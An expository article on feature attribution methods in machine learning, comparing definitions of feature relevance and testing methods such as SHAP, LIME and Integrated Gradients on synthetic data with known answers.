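# Defining feature attribution by functional dependence and testing attribution methods on synthetic data with known answers

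## What feature attribution is and why its right answers are hard to know

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model by identifying the parts of its input that are responsible for a prediction. A model is a function, usually fitted to past examples, that takes a list of values called features and returns an output such as a label or a probability. Features may be columns in a table, pixels in an image or words in a text. Given one input, an attribution method returns a score for each feature or set of features, and people read a high score as a sign that the feature mattered. Data scientists in medicine, finance and law use these scores to look for errors and biases in models too complex to read directly.

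Anyone who wants to check the scores needs a correct attribution to compare them with. For most models and most data, nobody has one.

### One prediction and its features

A made-up heart-risk model has three yes-or-no features. It returns "high risk" for everyone who smokes, and for non-smokers only if they have high blood pressure and are over 60.

| Patient | Smokes | High blood pressure | Over 60 | Output | Smallest set of features that settles the output |
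|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | high | smoking |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | high | blood pressure and age |
| 3 | no | no | no | low | smoking and blood pressure, or smoking and age |

Knowing that Patient 1 smokes is enough to determine the model's output, since no combination of the other two answers would change it. For Patient 2, two features are needed. For Patient 3, either of two equally small sets of features is enough, so even a model this simple may not have a single smallest set.

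The last column is an example of feature selection, which means choosing a smallest set of features that accounts for the output, without scoring them as attribution does. In *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021) treat attribution and selection as steps of one task, in which a method first scores how far each feature or group of features is responsible, then uses the scores to return a minimal responsible set. In their view, a correct selection should always follow from an attribution, and a method whose scores cannot yield one is suspect. Someone who only wants a rough ranking of features might reject this requirement, but it lets a tester judge a method right or wrong by the set it selects.

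The last column changes from row to row because it is instance-wise, meaning that the answer is worked out separately for each input. A global answer covers the whole dataset. For the toy model, the global answer is all three features, since each is needed for some patient. That is useful for deciding which columns to keep in the table, but Patient 1 learns almost nothing from it about her own result. Afchar and colleagues concentrate on the instance-wise problem because they consider it harder, with a greater risk of degenerate explanations.

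### The main families of methods

Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which is how fast the output changes when the feature's value changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed Integrated Gradients, which accumulates these slopes along a straight line from a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image, to the actual input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

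LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains a single prediction by sampling nearby inputs, running the original model on each, and fitting a linear model with few terms to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In attribution, the features are the players. They are revealed one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is how much revealing it changes the model's expected output, averaged over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values meet three conditions they thought desirable.

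Suppose all eight combinations of answers in the toy model are equally common. Five of them give "high risk", so if high risk counts as 1, the expected output is 0.625 before any answers are revealed. Patient 1's output is 1, and her Shapley values are about 0.46 for smoking and −0.04 each for blood pressure and age. These add up to 0.375, the difference between her output and the expected output. The scores for blood pressure and age are negative because the expected output falls to 0.5 when either her normal blood pressure or her being under 60 is revealed first. Selection leaves out both features for this patient, but they still receive non-zero scores, so a tester who wants a selected set has to decide what to do with them.

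Additive models predict with a sum of functions, each taking one feature or a small group of features, so a person can inspect each term separately. But there is sometimes more than one way to split the same overall function into terms, and Afchar and colleagues warn that the resulting interpretations may contradict each other.

Selector-predictors, such as L2X and INVASE, learn to select features during training. One network selects features for each input, and a second network predicts the label from the selected features alone. The two are trained together to predict accurately, with either a fixed number of selected features or a penalty for large selections.

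### Why the right answer is rarely available

Collected data usually include labels without the reasons for them. A hospital's table may list a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol and whether the patient had heart disease, but it has no column for which measurements account for the diagnosis. Researchers who test attribution methods on such tables therefore need a substitute for the right answers. *TabSHAP* (2026), a paper on explaining language models fine-tuned on tabular data, includes a heart-disease dataset of 1,025 records and 13 features. Among other comparisons, it checks its scores against SHAP scores computed for a different model, an ensemble of decision trees, which it calls a "proxy ground truth". Agreement with the proxy is some evidence that the paper's scores are sensible, but it can't establish that they are correct, because the two models may rely on different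 columns and the proxy's SHAP scores themselves need checking.

When people mark the evidence they would use to classify an image, for instance by drawing a box around the object, their marks may not match what a model uses. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre's images carry a small timestamp in the corner, and more of them show cancer, so the network may learn to predict from the timestamp. If it did, an attribution method that highlighted the tissue a radiologist would mark would agree with the radiologist but be wrong about the network. According to Zhou and colleagues, such agreement supports only the plausibility of an explanation and leaves open whether it is faithful to the model. Comparison with human marks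 can also penalise a correct attribution. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, examined by Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients gave weight to pixels on the leaf. A score based on a box around the butterfly would count those pixels as errors, although the leaf may well have helped the network recognise the species.

When an attribution looks strange, either the method has failed or the model has learned something strange and the attribution is correct. If the explanation for a heart-risk model gives most of the weight to the patient's postcode, the explanation alone doesn't show which has happened. Altering the highest-scoring features and checking whether the output drops is not a reliable test, because altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical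 test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of the altered data from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. For this reason, they designed their method from axioms, conditions that any attribution ought to satisfy, instead of from test results.

Attribution methods often give different answers for the same prediction, so we can't rely on their agreement in place of a known right answer. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, to the same predictions. One of their models was a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and a label for high or low risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the seven features were negatively correlated on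 multiple defendants, meaning that the features one method placed near the top tended to come near the bottom in the other. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and stronger still on news articles. Some pairs agreed consistently, such as plain gradients and SmoothGrad, a smoothed version of them, but those two compute nearly the same thing, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

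The same study included interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, 21 of whom had often run into disagreements between methods. In a separate online survey, people were asked how they resolve such disagreements. In 86% of responses, they either described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. The credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also found disagreement between methods. The overall rankings from SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

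Two methods can rank features differently because one is wrong, or because they compute different quantities and each computes its own correctly, so disagreement among these rankings doesn't show that most are wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to the first number, because it stays the smaller one all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation changes the numbers one at a time, in both orders. The output rises only when the last number changes, so each number gets half the credit. Both results follow from their methods' definitions, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring either seems "somewhat subjective".

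The main argument of Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is that every method of the kind they cover depends on choices, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with and which nearby inputs count as local. On this account, much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible". Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain in *Null importance* that the word can refer to a statistical association, a gain in predictive accuracy, a change in the function's output or a causal effect. A tester therefore has to choose one of these meanings before marking any answer right or wrong.

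### Data ground truth and model ground truth

The ground truth in a test is the attribution that the tester takes as correct under a stated definition of relevance. Even with the definition fixed, it could describe either the data or the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the two. The data ground truth is the set of features that the label depends on in the process that produced the data. The model ground truth is the set of features that the trained model's output depends on, whether or not the model has learned the real relationship. In the X-ray example, the data ground truth is diseased tissue, but the model ground truth may be the timestamp. An attribution that highlights the timestamp would then be correct about the model but wrong about cancer.

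A tester can't work out which features a model relies on from the labels it gets right. If the heart-risk table had a column for nicotine-replacement prescriptions that matched the smoking column in every row, a model could use either column, or some of each, and make exactly the same predictions on that table. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, suggests that something similar happens often in practice. Across 24 datasets, it compared the SHAP scores of pairs of models that made the same predictions. In about 35% of the pairs, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was below 0.5. In one illustration, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both class a defendant as high-risk, but the leading feature is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the regression. Both explanations in such a pair may be right,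 since models with matching predictions on a dataset can still be different functions.

Synthetic data are generated from a rule the designer knows, so the data ground truth is known too. If the designer produces the labels with the smoking, blood-pressure and age rule above, the last column of the table is the answer key, and a program can fill it in for as many patients as the test needs. The key may not be correct for a network trained on those patients, because the network may have learned only a rough approximation to the rule, or a different rule that uses the prescription column.

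Afchar and colleagues avoid this problem for most of the methods they test by using the exact probability of the label for each input, calculated from the rule itself, instead of a trained model. The function being explained is then the same as the process behind the data, so model errors can't affect the comparison. They reason that if a method goes wrong under these ideal conditions, people who use it on real data should worry. Testing a trained model takes more work. The designer must either construct data on which no model can do well without the planted features (those the label was made to depend on) or intervene on the inputs and measure what the model responds to. Synthetic data also makes interventions easier. Removing a feature from a natural image or a patient record means replacing it with an invented value, whereas a designer can generate synthetic examples with the feature already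 missing and include them in training.

In a test of this kind, the tester first defines feature relevance precisely enough to calculate it, including how much noise in the output to tolerate. Before building any data, the tester can compare this definition on paper with what gradients, baselines, Shapley values and learned selectors compute. The tester then builds synthetic data with planted features, makes sure that the model under test relies on them, runs the attribution methods and scores their answers. Real data come last because their correct attributions are unknown, so the tester needs other grounds for trusting or rejecting an attribution.

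## Choosing what it means for a feature to be relevant

Definitions of relevance that sound alike can give different results for the same feature. Raskutti and colleagues compare them by the condition each sets for a feature to be irrelevant. They call this condition null importance, after the null hypothesis in statistics. It is a convenient starting point because people who disagree on whether a feature should score 0.3 or 0.4 may still agree on when it should score zero.

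In the formulas below, Xⱼ is the feature in question, X₋ⱼ is all the other features, Y is the label and f is the model.

### Four notions of irrelevance

A feature Xⱼ is functionally irrelevant if the model f can be written as a function g of the other features alone, so that f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every input x, regardless of how often that input occurs in the data. Two weaker versions apply to a single input. The first requires that the output not change with Xⱼ anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the input. The second requires only that the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ be zero at that exact input. The slope version is by far the weakest. For example, x² has zero slope at 0, although its value changes everywhere around 0.

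Statistical irrelevance concerns the data instead of the model, and it can be marginal or conditional. A feature is marginally irrelevant if it is independent of the label, so knowing its value alone doesn't help predict the label. This means I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. A feature is conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the label once all the other features are known, or I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ) = 0.

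The risk-based notion defines a feature's relevance by its effect on predictive accuracy. It requires a class of models, such as all linear models, and a loss, which is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Let R be the lowest average loss that models in the class can reach with every feature, and R₋ⱼ the lowest they can reach without Xⱼ. Xⱼ is irrelevant if R₋ⱼ = R. Whether a feature is relevant can therefore depend on the class and the loss. For example, suppose the label is the square of one column and a second column holds that square. A linear model needs the second column to predict the label exactly, but a more flexible model can compute the square from the first.

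A feature is causally irrelevant if setting it to a different value would not change the distribution of the outcome: P(Y | do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y | do(Xⱼ = b)) for all values a and b. The "do" means that the value is set rather than just observed. For example, a thermometer reading is associated with infection but causally irrelevant to it, because raising the reading by holding the thermometer over hot tea does not cause an infection.

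Two older terms from feature selection overlap with these. Kohavi and John (1997) called a feature strongly relevant if leaving it out loses information about the label even when all the other features remain, which is the opposite of conditional irrelevance. A weakly relevant feature is not strongly relevant but adds information about the label to some smaller set of the other features, possibly the empty set.

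### When the notions agree

In the heart-risk example, all three features can be relevant under every notion. Suppose again that all eight combinations of answers are equally common, and that the rule produces the labels. Each feature is needed for some patient, and each is associated with the label. For example, three quarters of people with high blood pressure are at high risk, compared with half of those without it. Each feature also adds information about the label beyond what the other two provide, and leaving it out raises the error of any model flexible enough to express the rule. If the rule also describes how the risk comes about, each feature is causally relevant as well.

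Raskutti and colleagues prove which assumptions are enough for such agreement:

- Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the label is an exact and fairly smooth function of the features, and the feature can still vary while the others stay fixed.
- Conditional and risk-based irrelevance coincide if the model class contains the true relationship, both with and without the feature, and only the true probabilities minimise the loss. Squared error does not meet the second condition, because a model can minimise it by getting the average of Y right. A feature that affects only the spread of Y would then count as irrelevant.
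- Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if someone has assigned the feature's values at random, as in a drug trial.
- If the feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The reverse doesn't hold.

Collected data often break several of these conditions at once, since labels are noisy, columns overlap and nobody has randomised anything.

### XOR and duplicate features

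If we toss two fair coins and set the label to 1 when they land differently and 0 when they land the same, the label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the coins. Each coin alone is independent of the label, because the label is 1 half the time whether that coin lands heads or tails. Screening features one by one for association with the label will therefore discard both coins, although together they determine the label exactly. The conditional, functional and risk-based notions of relevance keep both, at least if the model class can express XOR.

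Forcing the first coin to land heads leaves the label at fifty-fifty, so the coin is irrelevant under the causal formula, which compares whole populations. Yet turning over just one coin after any particular toss always flips the label. Raskutti and colleagues class XOR features as causally relevant in their simulations, which fits the effect on a single toss better than it fits their own definition.

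Duplicate features, such as the smoking column and the prescription column that matches it, cause the opposite problem. Each column is marginally relevant because it is associated with the label, but conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information once the other is known. A data scientist could delete either column without losing accuracy, but not both. Kohavi and John call such features weakly relevant.

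Whether a duplicate feature is functionally relevant depends on the model. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are always equal and the label is their common value. The model f = x₂ does not depend on X₁. The model f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ makes the same predictions as the first model on every input that can occur, but it depends on both features. For example, changing x₁ alone to move from the input (0, 0) to (2, 0), which never appears in the data, changes its output from 0 to 1.

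Attribution methods differ in how they divide credit among duplicate features. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, point out that SHAP and LIME may spread importance over near-copies and hide which feature carries unique information. They propose a global score that divides the information a feature adds to a few closely related features by the information the whole group carries about the model's output. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a fully redundant feature gets 0. It did best on synthetic data with planted near-duplicates, while comparisons on real data were mixed. If smoking and prescriptions are each in the other's group, both get 0, even though the model may be useless if both were removed.

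Something similar happened on real data when Raskutti and colleagues scored 300 molecular measurements from 461 tumour samples. Half of the measurements had a correlation of at least 0.72 with some other measurement. One method, MinShap, scores a feature by its smallest contribution to any subset of the other features, and it gave all 300 a score of zero. A random forest trained on the same measurements still distinguished the two tumour types with an area under the curve of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

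The same researchers built ten kinds of synthetic data with known answers to compare the notions. Each had 18 features, 12 of them pure noise. When a method needed a model to explain, they mostly gave it the true function, much as Afchar and colleagues did. They graded the same scores from each method once for each notion, measuring the share of total importance that went to features irrelevant under that notion.

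The methods' grades changed a good deal with the notion of relevance. In one dataset, a first feature influenced a second, the second influenced a third, and only the third entered the rule for the label. The first two are causally relevant but conditionally irrelevant. SAGE, a Shapley method based on predictive loss, gave them substantial credit. That is a mistake if we want to know what they add once the third is known, but reasonable if we want to know what one could change upstream. In another dataset, the rule used both members of each near-identical pair. Integrated Gradients credited both, which is correct under the functional notion but not the conditional one. LOCO, which measures how much accuracy a model loses without one feature, scored them all so low that they were hard to tell from the noise features. Raskutti and colleagues decline to rank the methods on these results, and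 it's hard to see how they could have without first picking a notion of relevance.

### Suppressor variables

A shop weighs jars of honey. The first feature, X₁, is the scale reading, which is the weight of the honey, Z, plus the weight of the jar, D. The second feature, X₂, is the weight of the empty jar, D. The label, Y, is the weight of the honey, Z.

X₁ = Z + D, X₂ = D, Y = Z

Staff fill the jars without regard to the weight of the glass, so Z and D are independent. X₂ is therefore independent of Y, because a heavy jar is no more likely than a light one to hold a lot of honey. But the honey's weight is exactly X₁ − X₂, and X₁ alone doesn't determine it.

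Suppose that Z and D both have a variance of 1. Always guessing the average honey weight gives a mean squared error of 1, and knowing only the jar's weight doesn't reduce it. With the scale reading alone, the best linear prediction has an error of 0.5, because half of the variance in the reading comes from the jar. Using the reading and the jar's weight together reduces the error to 0.

X₂ is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the label by itself but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Marginal association excludes X₂. The conditional and risk-based notions include it, and in Kohavi and John's terms it is strongly relevant. Under functional dependence, a set of features accounts for an output if knowing their values determines the output, so X₁ and X₂ are selected together. The causal notion excludes both, since changing the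 recorded value of either feature doesn't change the amount of honey in the jar.

Medical data can have the same structure. A blood marker for a disease may have a different normal level in men and women, even though the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex will diagnose more accurately, which makes sex a suppressor. In photographs, lighting or weather may be a suppressor.

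### The case against crediting suppressors

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, last revised in April 2026, argue that a method that gives importance to suppressors is unfit for most of its intended uses. They require methods to satisfy what they call the statistical association property, which means that any feature with a non-zero score must be statistically associated with the label. They argue from how people use the scores. A doctor who sees sex near the top of an explanation may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex. Another doctor, who knows that it isn't, may reject a model that works well. A researcher looking for risk factors would investigate a variable that isn't one, and anyone looking for something to treat would pick a variable with no effect on the disease.

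The problem affects most of the well-known methods. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores by algebra for a case much like the honey jars. The label is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier is then linear, and its weights satisfy

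w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂

so X₂ has a non-zero weight whenever the noises are correlated. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights come to about 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂. The feature with no relation to the label has the slightly larger weight.

A gradient method returns these weights as its scores, and LIME returns scores nearly proportional to them. Integrated Gradients also credits X₂, as does permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures the loss in accuracy. SHAP credits it whether the version used treats features as independent or allows for their correlation. Pixel flipping, a common way of grading attributions by removing features and measuring the damage, also counts X₂ as important, so a tester who relied on it could mark down a method for giving a suppressor zero.

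A few methods do give X₂ exactly zero. Among them are the linear activation pattern, which is the covariance between each feature and the model's output, and FIRM, which measures how much the average output varies with the value of a feature. In the theoretical study, Wilming and colleagues explain this by the methods' use of correlations in the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation-aware version of SHAP uses them too and still credits X₂. The activation pattern and FIRM also measure each feature's relation to the output by itself. For the same reason, both would give zero to each coin in the XOR example.

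In an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested the methods on synthetic images. It generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, and each dataset had 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. Every image was the sum of three parts: a signal pattern whose sign gave the class, a distractor pattern whose strength was unrelated to the class, and correlated background noise. The signal covered the upper-left and lower-left corners, and the distractor covered the upper-left and upper-right. A classifier could therefore use the upper-right pixels to remove the distractor from the upper-left ones, as the shop uses the weight of the jar. The answer key included only the signal pixels, and any importance assigned to the right half of the image counted as a false positive.

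They trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest signal strength. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen signal pixel above a randomly chosen non-signal pixel, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP did moderately well. The activation pattern and FIRM came close to 1, as did PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the pattern idea to neural networks. The permutation methods gave the lower-left corner, which held only signal, much less importance than the upper-right corner, which held only distractor.

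These results establish that common methods credit suppressors even for a simple linear model. They are weaker evidence about which method is best, because the answer key is defined by marginal association, which is very close to what the activation pattern computes. The PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for single images also barely resembled those images, which suggests that the maps mostly reflected the dataset as a whole. Wilming and colleagues say that they don't expect their benchmark numbers to hold everywhere, and that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate.

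XOR is a more serious problem for the definition itself. In the coin example, the statistical association property would require a correct explanation to give both coins zero, even though together they completely determine the label. The 2021 paper calls relationships that cancel out in this way "rather irrelevant in practice", though it also acknowledges that its definition may fail when the information lies only in combinations of features. But one purpose Haufe and colleagues discuss is finding a disease that arises from an interaction between unknown genetic factors. If none of those factors were individually associated with the disease, their condition would not allow a method to highlight them.

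### The reply: the model does use the suppressor

Someone who wants to explain the model, rather than honey or disease, can reply that the model subtracts X₂, so a correct explanation has to report it. If a clerk enters the wrong jar weight, the output is wrong by the same amount. An explanation that assigned zero relevance to the jar weight would not help find the error.

This answer also follows from conditions that many people accept for attribution in general. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, analyse three of them. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline, as those of Integrated Gradients do. Sensitivity requires a score of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Linearity requires the scores for a sum of two models to be the sums of their scores. The honey formula is the sum of the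 models x₁ and −x₂. In the first model, X₂ scores zero by sensitivity. In the second, X₁ scores zero by sensitivity, so by completeness X₂ gets the entire change, −(x₂ − x₂′), where x₂′ is its baseline value. By linearity, X₂ gets this same score in the full formula. Any method that meets the three conditions must therefore give the suppressor a nonzero score unless its value equals its baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive, so a critic could accept the derivation and reject the conditions.

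Haufe and colleagues question what it means for a model to "use" such a feature. They observe that, in an example equivalent to the honey jars, the output is statistically independent of the suppressor, and a real change to the suppressor would not alter the output. Moving the honey to a heavier jar raises the scale reading by the weight of the extra glass, so the difference stays the same. The clerk's error does affect the output, because it changes X₂ but not X₁. Both claims about the formula are true, and the dispute is over which kind of change a reader of an explanation should have in mind.

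The difference matters in practice when the feature is a protected attribute such as sex. If the correction for sex in the blood-marker example is exact, the model's output is statistically independent of sex. This satisfies demographic parity, a fairness criterion that Raskutti and colleagues class as marginal irrelevance of the attribute to the output. But a man and a woman with the same marker reading can get different diagnoses, so the output still depends functionally on sex. An auditor who sees sex in the explanation has found a real dependence, but needs more information to tell whether it is a bias or corrects for one.

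The 2021 paper acknowledges that knowing a feature's influence on the output can help with debugging, and it suggests keeping only the features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. That would suit a researcher looking for risk factors, but it would drop the jar's weight, and with it the chance of catching the clerk's mistake. It is better to keep influence and association separate, since anyone with labelled data can test for association without an attribution method. Crediting a suppressor is an error if the score is meant as evidence about the disease, but a method that gives the suppressor zero is wrong if the test is whether it describes the model correctly.

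### Matching the notion to the question

| Question | Notion | What may still be true of an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| What does this model's output depend on? | functional | It is associated with the outcome in the data. |
| Which measurements vary with the disease? | marginal | It matters in combination with another feature, as in XOR. |
| Does a new test add anything to the ones a clinic already runs? | conditional | It duplicates another feature, or acts through one. |
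| Can we stop collecting this column without losing accuracy? | risk-based | It would help a different class of model. |
| What could we change to improve the outcome? | causal | It predicts the outcome well. |

Tests of attribution methods are usually meant to answer the first question, but checking features one at a time is not enough to answer it for a single prediction. Patient 3 in the heart-risk example stays at low risk if either blood pressure or age changes alone. A tester who changed one feature at a time would select only smoking, although the patient's smoking status alone doesn't determine the output. The definition therefore has to apply to sets of features, which Raskutti and colleagues leave for later work.

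## Defining the features behind one prediction by functional dependence

Afchar and colleagues define relevance for sets of features, where a set accounts for a prediction if every input with the same values on those features has the same output. Smoking and blood pressure together account for Patient 3's prediction, because every non-smoker with normal blood pressure is at low risk.

They begin with two principles. The first is that responsibility depends on the task. In sentiment analysis, it helps to give a negative score to a word that flips the meaning of a sentence. In a recommender system that learns only from what people played or bought, a negative score has no clear meaning, because not playing a song isn't evidence of dislike. No single scoring formula will therefore suit everyone. The second principle is that a correct selection must follow from the scores, whatever formula produces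 them. Because the first principle leaves the scoring open, the exact definition covers only selection.

### From a table to a functionality domain

A dataset is a collection of inputs paired with outputs. In set theory, such a collection is a relation, which can pair one input with several outputs. For example, two patients may give the same three answers even though only one of them has heart disease. A function is a relation that pairs every input with exactly one output.

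The outputs can be recorded labels or a model's predictions, so the definition can produce either a data ground truth or a model ground truth. A deterministic model's predictions are a function of the inputs, but recorded labels often aren't.

To find out whether a set of features I is enough, Afchar and colleagues erase all the others. The projection P_I keeps an input's values on I and sets the rest to zero, purely as a placeholder. Inputs that differed only in the erased features now look identical. If their outputs differ, the values on I can't determine the output. The functionality domain A_I contains the inputs for which this doesn't happen:

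A_I = { x : all inputs x′ with P_I x′ = P_I x have one and the same output }

The x′ in this formula include x itself, so an input with two conflicting labels is in no functionality domain. All inputs match on the empty set of features, so the empty set determines the output only if all outputs in the relation are equal.

The definition leads to two search problems:

- Global: find a smallest set I such that every input is in A_I.
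- Instance-wise: for one given input x, find a smallest set I such that x is in A_I.

The global problem matches a definition of relevance from Blum and Langley (1997), and the instance-wise problem extends that definition to single inputs. With n features, there are 2ⁿ sets to consider.

Database designers use a similar idea. One column of a table functionally determines another if rows that agree on the first always agree on the second, as a product code determines a product name. But database designers look for dependencies among all the columns, and each dependency must hold for the whole table. Here, only one column is the output, and the features that determine it can differ from row to row.

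### Testing all four subsets on AND

The AND function takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. Two features have four subsets, so we can test each subset at every input. In the table, "yes" means the subset fixes the output at that input.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes | {1} or {2} |
| (1, 0) | 0 | no | no | yes | yes | {2} |
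| (0, 1) | 0 | no | yes | no | yes | {1} |
| (1, 1) | 1 | no | no | no | yes | {1, 2} |

The inputs that match (1, 0) on the first bit are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their outputs are 0 and 1, so {1} fails. The inputs that match (1, 0) on the second bit are (0, 0) and (1, 0). Both have output 0, so {2} succeeds. Afchar and colleagues give the same example in an appendix, but their printed matrix swaps the answers for (1, 0) and (0, 1) relative to its stated axes.

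At (0, 0), either bit alone is a correct answer, because a zero in either position determines the output. Returning both bits would be wrong, since one of them is always unnecessary. A test whose answer key lists only one of the bits would therefore mark some correct methods wrong.

Duplicate columns produce ties for a different reason. The smoking column and the matching prescription column each determine the output for Patient 1, so {smoking} and {prescriptions} are separate answers under the definition. Afchar and colleagues regard such ties as natural.

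### Two properties of every correct answer

The first property, complementary dependence, says that if the feature set I fixes the output at x, it also fixes the output at every input that matches x on I. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let x′ be an input that matches x on I.
2. Any input that matches x′ on I also matches x on I, and the reverse holds too. The two inputs therefore have the same group of matching inputs.
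3. Whether an input belongs to A_I depends only on whether its group has a single output. Since x is in A_I, x′ is as well.

The second property is dependence hierarchy: if I fixes the output at x, so does any larger set J that contains I.

1. Let x′ be an input that matches x on J.
2. Because J contains I, x′ also matches x on I.
3. Because I fixes the output at x, x′ has the same output as x. This holds for every such x′, so J fixes the output too.

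Under complementary dependence, if a set of features fixes the output for one input, it also fixes the output for any input that matches on those features. One of the inputs may still have a smaller set of its own. Suppose that Patient 4 smokes, has high blood pressure and is over 60. Patient 2 has the same blood pressure and age answers, and those two features fix her output, so they also fix Patient 4's. But Patient 4's smallest set is smoking alone. Within this limit, the property lets us check a method's selections without an answer key.

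Hierarchy gives a quick way to find indispensable features, which are those that belong to every correct answer. If removing one feature from the full list leaves a set that doesn't fix the output, no smaller set without that feature can fix it either, so the feature is indispensable. For Patient 2, blood pressure and age are both indispensable, and they are enough together, so they are the only smallest set. For Patient 3, only smoking is indispensable, but it isn't enough alone and must be combined with either of two other features.

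### Which inputs count

The definition compares an input with the other inputs in the relation, so adding or removing inputs can change the answer. Afchar and colleagues illustrate this with a version of XOR that outputs 1 when the two features have the same sign and 0 when the signs differ. With all four sign combinations present, the answer is {1, 2} for every input, because changing either sign changes the output. They then remove the point where both features are negative.

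| Remaining point | Output | Smallest set | Features on tree 1's path | Features on tree 2's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.125, 0.125) | 0 | {1} | {1} | {1, 2} |
| (0.125, 0.125) | 1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| (0.125, −0.125) | 0 | {2} | {1, 2} | {2} |

The first point is now the only one with a negative first feature, so that feature alone determines its output. The third point is the only one with a negative second feature, so the second feature alone determines its output. The middle point still has a neighbour with the opposite output along each feature's axis, so determining its output requires both features.

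The last two columns come from two decision trees that classify all three points correctly. Tree 1 checks the first feature, returns 0 if it is negative, and otherwise checks the second. Tree 2 does the same but starts with the second feature. People often explain a tree's prediction by listing the features on the path from its root to the answer, but the two trees' paths contain different features for the first and third points. A training algorithm could return either tree, so the explanation might change from one run to the next. Afchar and colleagues conclude that being able to read a model's computation doesn't guarantee a good interpretation.

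Away from the axes, the two trees are the same function, which returns 1 only when both features are positive. The features on a path always determine the tree's output, but some may be unnecessary. At the third point, tree 1 tests the first feature before the second, although the second alone determines the output. Someone tracing the tree's steps would want to know that it tested the first feature, but the definition uses only inputs and outputs, so it must give the same answer for both trees.

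A neural network trained on the three points might instead have learned the full XOR function, which returns 1 at the missing corner. The answers are those in the table if we count only the inputs that can occur, called the support, but they become {1, 2} at every point if we also count the missing corner. One reason to prefer the support is that nobody receives the model's output for an impossible input, and training doesn't constrain that output.

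But considering only inputs in the support can bring in features that the model ignores. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that returns the opposite of its first bit and never reads the second, in a setting where the input (1, 0) is impossible. At (0, 0), the second bit fixes the output, because it can be 0 only when the first bit is also 0. So {2} is a correct smallest set under the definition.

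The proposed remedy is to prefer the explanation that covers more of the possible inputs. "The first bit is 0" covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), while "the second bit is 0" covers only (0, 0), so the second explanation is rejected as superfluous. This wouldn't help with the smoking and prescription columns, which cover exactly the same patients. To find out which column a model uses, a tester must include inputs on which the two differ.

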